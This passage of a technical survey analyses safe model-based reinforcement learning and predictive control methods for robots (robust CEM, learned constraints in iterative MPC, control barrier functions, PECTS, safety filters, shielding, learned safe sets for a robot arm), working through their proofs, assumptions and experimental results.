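In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) have a robot learn both its dynamics and its constraint from experience. At each step, the robot receives a signal of 1 if it has broken the constraint and 0 otherwise. A classifier built from 400 small decision trees learns to predict this signal from the state. If violations made up 1% of the data, a classifier that called every state safe would be right 99% of the time. To avoid this problem, the researchers store unsafe states separately and limit how many safe examples the classifier sees for each unsafe one.

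The dynamics model is an ensemble of four or five networks. Each network b predicts its own path for a candidate action sequence, and the planner computes

```
reward = Σ γ^t · average over b of r(s_b(t+1))
cost   = Σ β^t · maximum over b of c(s_b(t+1))
```

where r is the reward for a state, c is the classifier's verdict of 0 or 1, and γ and β are discounts. A sequence passes only if its cost is zero, which means that no network predicts a violation at any step. As in SAVED at its strictest setting, one dissenting network, which may be the one that is right, is enough to reject a plan. An average over five networks would reduce its predicted violation to a cost of only 0.2. The maximum gives no protection against errors of the classifier, however, because the same classifier judges every network's path.

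The optimizer draws 500 action sequences per round and normally fits its next distribution to the 12 with the highest reward among those that pass the constraint check. If fewer than 12 pass, it uses only those. If none passes, it uses the 12 with the lowest cost, and if the search ends there, the robot executes the first action of the most rewarding of the 12. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the more common approach, used by LS3, of subtracting a penalty for violations. If only 3 of 500 sequences pass, a penalized search that keeps 12 has to include 9 that break the constraint, and these shift the next distribution toward further violations.

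The stricter rule also has a weakness. If only one sequence passes, the distribution fitted to it has no spread. The search stops when the spread is small, so it returns that sequence at once. If only one of 500 sequences passes, it may well have passed because of an error in the model or the classifier.

When no sequence passes, the discount β = 0.4 makes the search postpone the violation. A violation at the first step has a weight of 1, while violations at all seven later steps together have a weight of only 0.67. The car would therefore brake once the planner predicts a collision with the wall. But the horizon is only eight steps of 0.1 s, so at full speed the planner would first predict a collision 8 m from the wall, when the car needs 10 m to stop. The method has no terminal set and no backup controller, so the car can enter irrecoverable states whenever stopping takes longer than the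 horizon. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, a cost model that predicts more than one step ahead.

The experiments tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones and movable vases. Level 2 has more obstacles than level 1. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps.

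| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with penalties | Random search with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The three planners used the same kinds of dynamics model and classifier, so the differences come mainly from the optimizer. Robust CEM had between 62% and 93% fewer violations than the better of the two baselines, but its reward was slightly lower. In its worst task, it still broke the constraint at 2.3% of steps. Such mistakes were tolerable because the robot could keep driving after a violation. The robot also received the relative coordinates of the obstacles instead of the usual simulated lidar readings, which probably made the constraint easier to learn. Each method ran only three times per task.

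The model-free baselines, CPO and a version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty, had far more violations in training. Both had a target of 10 violations per episode, and setting it much lower sharply reduced their reward. Liu and colleagues claim that their method needs 40 times less data than these algorithms, but their figures, 4 million steps for the baselines and 10,000 for their method, give a factor of 400. All of these comparisons date from 2020.

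### Learning the constraints of a repeated task

*Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC* (Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli, 2020) makes stricter assumptions and obtains a bound on the task-level risk. The machine repeats one task from the same starting state. Its dynamics are linear and exactly known, apart from random disturbances within known limits. The allowed states form a convex region with flat sides, and the controller is given only some of the sides. After each run, an exact check labels every visited state as allowed or forbidden. The paper also assumes that the task would be feasible if the controller were given all the sides, and that every run continues to the end even after a violation, as it can in a simulator.

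In the first run, the controller knows only some sides of the constraint set and may cross an unknown one. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, then separates the allowed states from the forbidden ones. In the experiments, the program classifies 1,000 random points and takes the convex hull of those labelled allowed. This hull, cut off at the known sides, is the estimated constraint set for the next run. The controller plans so that every predicted state stays inside this set under every possible disturbance. The estimate changes only after a run with a violation.

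The estimate may be wrong, so the bound comes from testing the resulting controller. If a controller fails in more than a fraction ε of its runs, the chance of N successes in a row is less than (1 − ε)^N. This is at most β if

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

After that many successful runs in a row with the same estimate, the probability of a failed run is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. At 95% confidence, a limit of 30% takes 9 successful runs, 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 299. The arithmetic is the same as for the warehouse robot's clean rollouts, but here each sample is a complete run of the actual task, so the bound covers the whole task, including the effect of the classifier's mistakes. It stops applying if the starting state, the constraints or the disturbances change.

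Any number of runs may fail before the bound applies. Bujarbaruah and colleagues wanted to limit the failure probability in every run, but they gave this up because the controller starts without data. The confidence also applies to only one estimate. If the program goes through ten bad estimates, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The proof also requires consecutive successes, but the algorithm as printed does not reset its count of successful runs after a violation.

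For tasks where no failure is acceptable, the researchers replace the support vector machine with the convex hull of the origin, which they assume is allowed, and all the allowed states visited so far. Because the true region is convex, this hull lies inside it. If the planning problem has a solution with this hull as the constraint set, no later run can fail. However, the hull then stops growing because every later state lies inside it, so the controller never discovers a better route outside. An obstacle in the middle of the workspace would violate the convexity assumption.

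The controller in this design computes its terminal set instead of learning it. Because the dynamics are linear and known, it can calculate the states from which a fixed feedback rule stays within the estimated constraints until the task ends, whatever the disturbances. The machine therefore can't enter a state that is irrecoverable under the estimated constraints, but it can enter one that is irrecoverable under the real ones. For example, if the support vector machine places a wall 1 m too far away, the terminal set includes states from which the machine stops up to 1 m past the real wall. Using the convex hull of allowed states as the estimate rules this out. If an estimate leaves no feasible plan, Bujarbaruah and colleagues suggest rescaling the set until one exists, but they do not analyse the effect on safety, which could resemble that of LS3's falling threshold.

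The method was tested on a simulated system with two state variables and a target in the corner between two unknown constraint boundaries. The final controller failed in 4% of 100 test runs when the permitted failure probability was 50%, and in 1% when it was 30%. The bounds were therefore very loose in this example, but a tighter bound would have required many more successful runs. The average cost was 7% lower than that of a controller that knew the constraints in the first case, and 3% lower in the second. Both estimated sets extended beyond the true region, so the controller stayed closer to the real boundary. Using the convex hull led to no failures and a 4% higher cost.

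### What a control barrier function adds

A control barrier function can take the place of a terminal set. It assigns a number h(s) to every state s, which must be negative in every unsafe state. From every state with h(s) ≥ 0, some available action must also lead to a next state s′ with

h(s′) ≥ κ h(s),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the controller always chooses such an action, h can shrink but never becomes negative, so the states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. The test applies to each step of a plan, so even a plan of one step is safe if the barrier and the model are exact.

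For the car, the function d − v²/10 is a valid barrier, where d is the distance to the wall. It gives the margin left after stopping, and it is valid because full braking keeps it constant. The distance d alone is not a valid barrier, because when the car is half a metre from the wall at 10 m/s, d is positive but no action keeps it positive. κ determines how early the car has to slow down. At full speed, the margin shrinks by 1 m per step. With κ = 0.95, it may shrink by at most 5% per step, so the car may hold full speed only while the margin is at least 20 m, which means at least 30 m from the wall. With κ = 0, the car may hold full speed until it is 11 m from the wall.

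It is easy to find a function that is negative in all unsafe states, but much harder to guarantee that a suitable action always exists. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (Yin, So et al., 2025) points out that many predictive controllers use functions that meet only the first condition, which invalidates their safety guarantee. Checking the second condition for a neural network can be intractable.

### PECTS: a barrier with a limited slope

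*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, a system that learns the barrier together with the dynamics. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the robot can learn where it would collide without actually colliding, whereas Liu's robot has to break the constraint to get an unsafe example.

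The barrier is a neural network with outputs between −1 and 1. Training pushes its value above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones, and errors on unsafe states count double. A third loss term encourages the barrier condition to hold for the states and actions the robot has already tried.

The dynamics are random, so PECTS requires the expected value of h at the next state to be at least κh(s). Computing this expectation exactly for a neural network would take too long during planning. PECTS uses a lower bound instead, which is possible because the network has a limited Lipschitz constant L: its output can change by at most L times the distance between two states. If a dynamics network predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the next state, the root-mean-square distance of the next state from μ is √tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. The expected barrier value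 is then at least h(μ) − L√tr(Σ), so the condition is certain to hold under that network if

h(μ) − κh(s) − L√tr(Σ) ≥ 0.

The left side is the safety margin. In the experiments, L = 1 and κ = 0.95, and √tr(Σ) is about 0.0013 for the simulated unicycle robot's noise. A robot that stands still then passes the test only if h is at least 0.026, so PECTS makes it keep a small distance from the boundary.

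The planner simulates each action sequence with several particles, drawing one of the dynamics networks at random for each particle at each step. If any particle fails the safety test, the planner replaces the actions up to that step with those of a randomly chosen sequence that is still safe, and continues with the remaining actions. It then samples a second batch around the reward-weighted average of these sequences. The planner executes the first action of the best second-batch sequence that passes the test, rather than the average, because an average of safe paths can run into an obstacle.

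If every sequence fails at the same step, the search restarts. After five failed attempts, the planner drops both the barrier constraint and the task reward and maximizes the safety margin, with most weight on the earliest steps. This is safer than LS3, which loosens the test and keeps maximizing reward, but there is no proof that it brings the robot back to safety.

### What the PECTS proof requires

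The proof builds on a theorem by Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. If the barrier condition holds in expectation at every step, the probability of leaving the set h ≥ 0 within K steps is at most

```
(ξ² / (λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) · e^λ

λ = κ^K · h(s(0)) / δ        ξ = σ√K / δ
```

Here δ is the most h can fall below its expected value in one step, and σ² bounds its variance. Cosner and colleagues bound the risk for a fixed number of steps because unbounded noise can make a guarantee for all time impossible, as it does for the warehouse robot.

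Kaypak and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem that accounts for how rarely large disturbances occur. They also prove that a large enough safety margin can compensate for errors in the learned dynamics. If the predicted mean is off by at most ε_μ and the model underestimates the spread by at most ε_q, the condition holds for the real robot whenever the margin is at least L(ε_μ + ε_q).

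The guarantee for the real robot therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The learned barrier is negative in every unsafe state, so there are no false acceptances.
- The robot starts in a state with h ≥ 0.
- At every step, the planner finds an action whose margin exceeds the effect of the model error.
- The barrier and the dynamics model no longer change.

The robot can directly check only its starting value of h. Training encourages the other conditions to hold but does not guarantee that they do, and the sizes of the model errors are unknown. If the barrier wrongly treats a dead end as safe, PECTS can lead the robot into a state from which it cannot recover.

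Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound is of little use for a long task. The output range of the network guarantees only δ = 2. With that value, the simulated car's noise and a barrier value of 0.1, the original theorem bounds the risk at 92% over 25 steps, or half a second. The second version bounds it at about 0.1% over 25 steps but 37% over 50. An episode of the circle task lasts 1,000 steps, over which the factor κ^K reduces λ to almost nothing, so neither version gives a useful bound. In the car episode that Kaypak and colleagues plot, the original bound stays near one throughout. The second is close to zero for a horizon of 25 steps but rises near obstacles for horizons of 40 and 50.

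### Experiments with learned barriers

The simulations use three robots: a unicycle that turns and drives forward, a car with a steering angle, and a point mass controlled by its acceleration. Each either follows a circular path between walls or drives to a goal among obstacles. The closest baseline, PETS+SC, adds a classifier trained on the same sensor's labels and a penalty of 1,000 for unsafe states to the planner of Chua and colleagues.

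| Task | Safe episodes, PECTS | Safe episodes, PETS+SC | Performance, PECTS | Performance, PETS+SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100% | 100% | reward 1195 | reward 1275 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100% | 100% | 99.9% success | 90.8% success |
| Car, circle | 100% | 89.5% | reward 1154 | reward 1239 |
| Car, goal | 100% | 100% | 98.0% success | 77.4% success |
| Point mass, circle | 100% | 100% | reward 1107 | reward 1149 |
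| Point mass, goal | 100% | 100% | 100% success | 99.5% success |

PECTS was the only method with no violations in any of the six tasks. Three model-free algorithms, trained for ten times as many episodes, each had violations in at least four. But the ordinary classifier also had no violations in five tasks, and it earned more reward on all the circle tasks. Each PECTS figure covers 1,000 episodes from only five trained controllers, so the experiment could easily have missed an occasional training run that produces an unsafe controller. The results also don't include the number of collisions during training.

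These tasks hardly test whether the barrier can replace a terminal set. The unicycle and the car set their speed directly and can stop within one step, so they have almost no irrecoverable states. The point mass needs up to half a second to stop, which is the length of its 25-step horizon. Its sensor also enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the square of the speed at which the robot approaches it, which means the researchers built the stopping distance into the labels by hand. They list the need for such sensors as a limitation.

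Yin and colleagues' experiments are a better test, although their planner knows the dynamics and the constraint in advance. Yin and colleagues train a neural network barrier on the worst constraint value that an existing controller would reach from each state, so the labels depend on future states, as a safe-set classifier's labels do. They prove that the exact worst value is a valid barrier, but the network only approximates it.

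In one simulation, a drone had to fly through a narrow corridor close to the ground. With a 10-step horizon, the planner with the learned barrier started descending before any predicted state touched an obstacle. It did not crash at any horizon tested, while a similar planner that used the constraint function itself as a barrier avoided crashes consistently only with longer horizons. On a simulated race track at 12 m/s, with 15-step plans, the learned barrier reduced the crash rate from 46% to 4%. In a separate test with random disturbances, the car touched the edge of the track in almost every run with every method, but with the learned barrier it almost never left the track completely.

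## Controllers with a known safe set and an uncertain model

SAVED and LS3 learn where the robot is safe, and an error can lead the robot into a state from which it cannot recover. Other controllers learn only the dynamics. An engineer gives them a safe region, often small, and a backup controller that keeps the machine safe once it is there. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* that such a machine can stay safe with a stated probability while it learns its model.

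### What the proof takes as given

Koller and colleagues write the next state, given state x and action u, as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known but imperfect model, such as the textbook equations of a pendulum, and g is its unknown error. The system has no random disturbances. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, estimates g from recorded movements. For each state-action pair z = (x, u), it gives a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near the data and large far from them.

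The proof rests on these assumptions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error g(z) lies within βσ(z) of μ(z) for every prediction the planner makes, at all times together.
- Once the machine has entered the safe region X_safe, the backup controller keeps it within the constraints forever.
- The engineer knows the allowed states and actions, and these sets and X_safe are convex with flat sides.
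- The functions h and g are smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change.
- The machine starts in X_safe and measures its state exactly.

The first assumption demands the most. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that no such bound exists for arbitrary functions. A known theorem supplies one if g belongs to a class of smooth functions matched to the Gaussian process and its complexity, measured by a norm, is at most B. The factor is then

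β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where λ describes the measurement noise and γ how much the data can reveal about g. The designer has to assume a value for B, because a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a sharp bend in g between two data points.

The second assumption is weaker than control invariance, because the machine may leave X_safe under the backup controller as long as it never leaves the allowed states.

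### From an error bound to a set of possible states

The first prediction of a plan starts from a measured state, but every later one starts from a set of states the machine might have reached. Koller and colleagues describe these sets as ellipsoids. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the planner approximates the dynamics by a linear function around the centre, moves the ellipsoid accordingly and then enlarges it by

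βσ(z̄) + L_g·l + ½·L_h·l².

Here z̄ is the centre with its planned action, and l is the largest distance from the centre to any point in the set. The first term accounts for the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre. The second accounts for the change in g across the set, where g changes at a rate of at most L_g. The third accounts for the curvature of h, which L_h bounds.

These sets can grow quickly. Suppose a robot moves along a line, βσ is 10 cm at every step, and the second term adds 20% of the current half-width. Without feedback, the half-width of the interval is 10 cm after one step, then 22, 36, 54 and 74 cm. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with feedback rules, which add a correction proportional to the machine's deviation from the centre. If the correction halves the deviation at each step, the half-widths become 10, 17, 22, 25 and 28 cm, and never exceed 34 cm.

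The planner then solves this problem:

```
choose      u(0), …, u(T−1)
to minimize the cost of the task
subject to  R(0) = { current state }
            R(k+1) = m(R(k), u(k))       k = 0, …, T−1
            R(k) ⊂ X                     k = 1, …, T−1
            every action that u(k) can
            produce on R(k) lies in U    k = 0, …, T−1
            R(T) ⊂ X_safe
```

R(k) is the ellipsoid at step k, m is the calculation just described, and U is the set of allowed actions. Because the sets have flat sides, checking whether a whole ellipsoid fits inside a set takes one inequality per side. If a side has the form aᵀx ≤ b, an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q satisfies it when aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b. This check covers every state in the ellipsoid, whereas 20 rollouts test only 20 states.

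### Keeping the old plan when no new one is found

Learning MPC guarantees a permitted plan at every step by shifting the old plan and appending one action. That argument does not work here, because X_safe need not be invariant and the last ellipsoid may not fit inside it one step later. Koller and colleagues instead allow for steps where the planner finds no permitted plan. The machine then continues its last permitted plan and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends.

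The theorem states that the machine is δ-safe, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, it never breaks a constraint on its states or actions. The proof is by induction, given that all the error bounds are right.

1. The machine starts in X_safe. Until the planner finds a first plan, the backup controller keeps the machine within the constraints.
2. When the planner finds a plan, the ellipsoids contain the true future states. The plan therefore respects the constraints and ends in X_safe. The machine executes the first action.
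3. At the next step, the planner tries again. If it finds a new plan, that plan also ends in X_safe, and the argument repeats.
4. If it finds none, the machine follows the rest of the old plan. The old ellipsoids still contain the true states, so it reaches X_safe, where the backup controller takes over until a new plan is available.

In the earlier example, the car was 14 m from the wall and planned three steps at full speed, then two of full braking. If the planner fails after the first step, the car carries out the other four. It is then 9.1 m from the wall and moving at 9 m/s, and the backup controller stops it with 1 m to spare.

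A single δ covers the whole run because all the uncertainty lies in g, which is unknown but fixed. If the bounds are right everywhere, the controller never violates a constraint, and the probability that they are wrong somewhere is at most δ. The warehouse robot, by contrast, received a new risk allowance with every decision.

The proof also doesn't depend on how good the search is. When no new plan passes the test, the machine follows the stored plan, which has already passed the full test. LS3 instead loosens its test when no plan passes.

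### Experiments with a pendulum and a cart

In the first simulation, an inverted pendulum had to collect informative data about its own dynamics without falling over. With a one-step plan, the pendulum could move only one step outside the safe region and soon gained little new information. A four-step plan worked best. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, so the controller became too cautious, especially at first.

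In the second simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pole from −2 to 2.6 along a rail that ends at 3. The planner used two plans with the same first action: a short safety plan back to X_safe and a longer performance plan for estimating the task's objective function. A driver similarly needs to look further ahead to take a bend well than to brake in an emergency. For comparison, Koller and colleagues removed the safety plan and the fallback, and approximated the constraints with chance constraints on the performance plan.

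| Length of performance plan | Failures, no safety plan | Failures, two-step safety plan | Cost, no safety plan | Cost, two-step safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | above 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs cover only successful runs in the last episode. With five steps, the comparison controller failed because it did not account for the later effects of its actions. Koller and colleagues suspect that with 15 steps it often found no feasible plan and had no fallback plan. The safety plan prevented both kinds of failure, but with the shorter performance plans the cart hardly got its task done. Each failure rate comes from 48 runs (six repetitions of eight episodes), so even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

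The experiments did not meet the first assumption of the proof as stated. Koller and colleagues considered the theoretical β too conservative and set it to 2. If the errors followed a bell curve, two standard deviations would cover any one of them 95% of the time, which is much weaker than covering all of them together. They also designed the backup controllers from the true equations of the pendulum and the cart, which the learning part did not have. The experiments show that the fallback works when the backup controller is good, but they don't test how a designer would obtain one for an unknown machine.

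### Filtering the actions of another controller

The same fallback can protect a controller that does not account for safety. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) places a filter between the machine and any source of actions, such as a neural network or a student driver. At each step, the filter looks for a plan that ends in a known safe region and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed action can start a plan that ends in that region, the filter leaves it unchanged.

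If the filter finds no plan of N steps, it looks for one of N − 1 steps, then shortens the plan by one more step at each later time step until a full plan is possible again or the machine reaches the safe region, where the backup controller takes over. With an exact model, the rest of the last plan always solves the shorter problem. When the model is uncertain, plans may pass only through states and actions where the model's uncertainty is low. Like Koller and colleagues, Wabersich and Zeilinger aim to limit the probability of any violation during the whole run, and they treat the dynamics as fixed but unknown, without random disturbances.

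With a filter, the safety proof does not depend on the learned controller, which may change at any time. But the nearest safe action can be a poor one, as Koller and colleagues show with a small example. A machine at position 0 can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. The best position is −1, which is forbidden, and the second best is 1. A controller that ignores the constraint proposes to move left. The nearest safe action is to stay, so the machine stays at 0 forever, although it could have moved to 1. Koller and colleagues therefore plan for safety and performance together.

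### The tube in probabilistic certification

Wabersich and colleagues extend the filter to machines with random disturbances, including disturbances with no upper limit, in a method they call probabilistic model predictive safety certification. The method uses a linear model with matrices A and B, and tracks both the true state x and a nominal state z, which moves exactly as the model predicts with no disturbance. The machine executes the planned action v plus a correction K(x − z), which pulls the true state back towards the nominal state.

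The difference x − z comes from model error and noise, and the correction keeps it from growing without limit. Wabersich and colleagues compute a set R, the tube, that contains this difference with a chosen probability at each time. It is the sum of two sets. One contains the effect of every model error within the assumed bounds, and the other contains the effect of the noise at any one step with a stated probability. The filter solves this problem for a proposed action u_L:

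```
choose      v(0), …, v(N−1)
to minimize ‖ u_L − v(0) − K(x − z(0)) ‖
subject to  z(i+1) = A z(i) + B v(i)     i = 0, …, N−1
            z(i) ∈ X, tightened by R     i = 0, …, N−1
            v(i) ∈ U, tightened by KR    i = 0, …, N−1
            z(N) ∈ Z_f
```

Tightening X by R means keeping only the nominal states around which the whole tube fits inside X. The filter can then ignore the noise while planning. In a simulated driving task, the car must stay within 1 m of the centre line and the nominal car must stay within 0.87 m, which leaves 13 cm for the tube. The car can brake at 6 m/s², but the plan may command only 5.4 m/s², so some braking power remains for the correction.

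The proof relies on starting each plan from the nominal state that the previous plan predicted, rather than from the measured state, as ordinary MPC does. Noise never moves the nominal state, so even an extreme disturbance cannot make the problem infeasible. The terminal region Z_f is control-invariant for the nominal model and lies within the tightened constraints, so the shifted-plan argument applies without change. Measurements affect the machine only through the correction K(x − z) and the filter's objective.

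*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a safety filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Its terminal region need not be invariant, so an engineer can define it from experience instead of through a demanding computation. Without invariance, the planning problem can become infeasible, so the controller has to store its last plan and switch to it when this happens. New measurements rule out some of the possible model parameters, so the set of states from which the filter finds a plan never shrinks.

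### What the 98% refers to

The theorem of Wabersich and colleagues guarantees that

P[x(k) ∈ X] ≥ p_x and P[u(k) ∈ U] ≥ p_u for every step k.

This is a limit for each time step, whereas δ-safety limits the risk of the whole run.

For the simulated car, both probabilities were 98%, and an episode lasted 60 steps. Suppose the remaining 2% is split evenly, with 1% for a model error outside the bounds and 1% for the noise at each step. The union bound then shows only that the risk over an episode is at most 1% + 60 × 1% = 61%. Lowering this limit to 5% while keeping 1% for the model would require a noise allowance of about 0.07% per step, and therefore a wider tube.

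The probabilities are also conditioned only on what is known at the start of the run. If a gust later pushes the car out of its tube, a violation at the next step may be very likely. The guarantee still holds because it averages over all possible runs, including those without such a gust.

The car learned to follow a curving path by trying out different controllers. Its filter used a model estimated from 30 seconds of driving and planned three seconds ahead. The terminal region was the centre of the road, with the car pointing straight ahead. The car left the road in many of the first 30 episodes without the filter, and in none of them with it. Over 100 repetitions, the car learned slightly more slowly on average with the filter, and its final performance was slightly worse.

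### Replacing the safe region with a classifier

Both proofs fail if a learned classifier replaces the known terminal region, but at different points. In the proof of Koller and colleagues, the error bounds still ensure that the machine reaches the end of its plan, but we can no longer assume that the backup controller keeps it safe from there. If the stored plan leads to even one state that the classifier wrongly approved, the backup controller takes over too late.

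False rejections, however, do not affect this proof. If the classifier approves only part of the true safe region, the machine stays safe but may get less done, because the planner finds fewer plans and the machine relies more often on the old plan and the backup.

The proof by Wabersich and colleagues does not hold if the classifier accepts unsafe states or rejects safe ones. It relies on a rule that keeps the nominal state inside Z_f, but a classifier's accepted set may have gaps even if every state in it is safe. The shifted plan can then end in a gap, so there may be no permitted plan at the next step. The tube is unaffected, since it depends only on the model error, the noise and the correction. Storing the last plan, as Didier and colleagues do, would make false rejections tolerable again, provided that a backup controller is known for the accepted states.

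The test also changes because there is generally no formula for checking a whole ellipsoid against a neural network at once. Scoring sampled points instead leaves the states between them unchecked.

A designer could recover a guarantee by showing that, with probability at least 1 − η, the classifier wrongly accepts none of the states where the planner might end a plan. The risk over the whole run of Koller's controller would then be at most δ + η. An error rate of η on test data would not be enough, because optimization may steer plans toward the states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

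### Simulating the backup controller instead

Model predictive shielding, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), avoids most of this learning problem because it needs no classifier for the large safe set. Before the machine executes a learned action, the program predicts the next state and simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps. If the simulated machine stays within the constraints and reaches a small, known invariant set, the next state is recoverable, and the machine executes the learned action. Otherwise the backup controller acts. As long as the simulation is exact, the machine always remains in a state from which the backup has been shown to work.

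*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives a robot example in which the backup applies the brakes and the known safe states are those at rest. The same method works for the car with the wall ahead. When the car is 12 m from the wall at full speed, the program predicts that one more fast step leaves 11 m. Simulated braking then takes 10 m, so the program allows the step. At 11 m, another fast step would leave only 10 m, so the car brakes and stops 1 m from the wall. The check reproduces the condition d > v²/10, which a safe-set classifier would have to learn from examples.

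At full speed, the check needs 20 simulated steps of braking for each decision. It also tests each state with only one backup controller. If the backup brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m to stop, so the shield rejects a fast car 15 m from the wall even though full braking could stop it in time. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a search for the plan back to safety with the highest reward. But as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out, all these methods still need a description of the safe states.

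The most serious weakness is that the method depends on the model. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 m/s² and the simulation still uses 5 m/s², the car starts braking 11 m from the wall and hits it at 3.5 m/s.

### A shield with a learned model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a linear backup controller with a known invariant set and simulate it with dynamics learned by Gaussian processes. The Gaussian processes predict an ellipsoid of states for each step of the recovery. The shield allows the learned action only if every ellipsoid avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

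If each recovery fails with probability at most ε_t, the risk of the whole run is at most the sum of the ε_t. Goodall and Belardinelli keep this sum finite in an endless run by letting ε_t shrink. Certifying an ε_t of 0.001% by sampling, with 99% confidence, would take about 460,000 rollouts without a failure per decision. The ellipsoids replace these rollouts with one calculation, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps N.

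The calculation is less strict than that of Koller and colleagues. It replaces the true distribution at each step with a bell curve of the same mean and spread, and the proof assumes that the difference is negligible. The ellipsoids are also only large enough to limit the risk to ε_t for one flat boundary at one predicted step. With two boundaries and 100 steps, the union bound for a single recovery is 200ε_t, so a strict proof would need larger ellipsoids.

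In ten simulated tasks, the shielded controller had no violations at the end of training, although some occurred early on, before the model was well calibrated. Two older shields also had none, but they used the exact dynamics and ran without noise. In seven tasks, the shielded controller earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods without violations. The reward lost to safety varied by task. The shielded controller earned more than any other method on a mountain-driving task, but on a task in which a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, it earned 31, compared with 152 for a method that was safe 98% of the time.

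The hardest task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the robot never executed a learned action. It earned the full reward for staying upright and nothing for hopping forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small invariant set they could verify for it. They suggest learning backup controllers that can stabilize the robot over a larger region, which would again require verifying a learned component.

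## A robot arm whose learned safe set is not quite invariant

A safe region that an engineer can verify may be very small, as it was for the hopping robot. Lunardi and colleagues instead train a neural network to describe a large safe set for a robot arm whose equations they know. The network makes small errors, so the set is not exactly control-invariant. They therefore look for weaker properties that would still keep the arm safe, and for controllers that can use them.

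### The fastest speed from which the arm can stop

The target set contains every state from which the arm can come to rest within M steps without hitting an obstacle or exceeding a joint or motor limit. This set is control-invariant because an arm at rest can stay at rest. The network takes the joint positions q and a direction of motion d, and predicts the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop, rather than a safe or unsafe label. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², this speed would be √(10 × distance to the wall), or 10 m/s at 10 m and 7.1 m/s at 5 m.

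La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, developed the method that produces the training data. For a random q and d, a solver works on this problem:

```
choose      a starting speed γ and the actions u(0), …, u(M)
to maximize γ
subject to  starting positions = q, starting velocities = γd
            the arm's equations, at every step
            the limits on joints, motors and collisions
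            x(M) = x(M+1), so the arm ends at rest
```

If the arm could also stop from a slightly higher speed, γ would not be the maximum, so the starting state lies on the boundary of the safe set. La Rocca and colleagues prove that this is true even if the solver finds only a local maximum. An older approach uses a solver to check whether the arm can stop from each of many random states, and trains a classifier on the results. It needs far more samples, and it labels a state unsafe whenever the solver fails to find a solution that exists.

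A single maximum speed per direction describes the safe set only if every lower speed is also safe. To prove this, La Rocca and colleagues replay the stopping motion more slowly. At half speed, the arm follows the same path, so it hits nothing new. The torque needed to accelerate the joints falls to a quarter, while the torque that holds the arm up against gravity stays the same. The total therefore lies between the original torque and the holding torque, which are both within the motors' limits.

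The slower motion also takes twice as long. That does not matter for the set La Rocca and colleagues considered, which places no limit on the stopping time. Lunardi and colleagues later limited the stopping time to M steps, and the slow-motion argument alone does not cover that smaller set.

### How much error the margin α absorbs

The controller accepts a state with joint speed ‖v‖ if

‖v‖ ≤ (1 − α) φ(q, d),

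where φ is the network's prediction and α is a safety margin between 0 and 1. With α = 10%, the car at 10 m from the wall may drive at 9 m/s instead of 10.

On a simulated arm with three joints and a speed limit of 10 rad/s per joint, the network of La Rocca and colleagues had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.175 rad/s on new states. The older classifier approach had an error of 0.369 rad/s. Only overestimates cause false acceptances. If the true limit is φ* and the network overestimates it by e, the margin prevents a false acceptance when

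α ≥ e / (φ* + e).

For an error of 0.175 rad/s, this requires a margin of 1.7% where the true limit is 10 rad/s, 15% where it is 1 rad/s and 47% where it is 0.2 rad/s. A percentage margin therefore protects least where the arm has to move slowly, for example when a joint approaches the end of its range. Lunardi and colleagues found that their network's errors were also larger at low speeds. They had few training examples at those speeds, so they duplicated them until all speeds were about equally common.

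### A safe set with a gap

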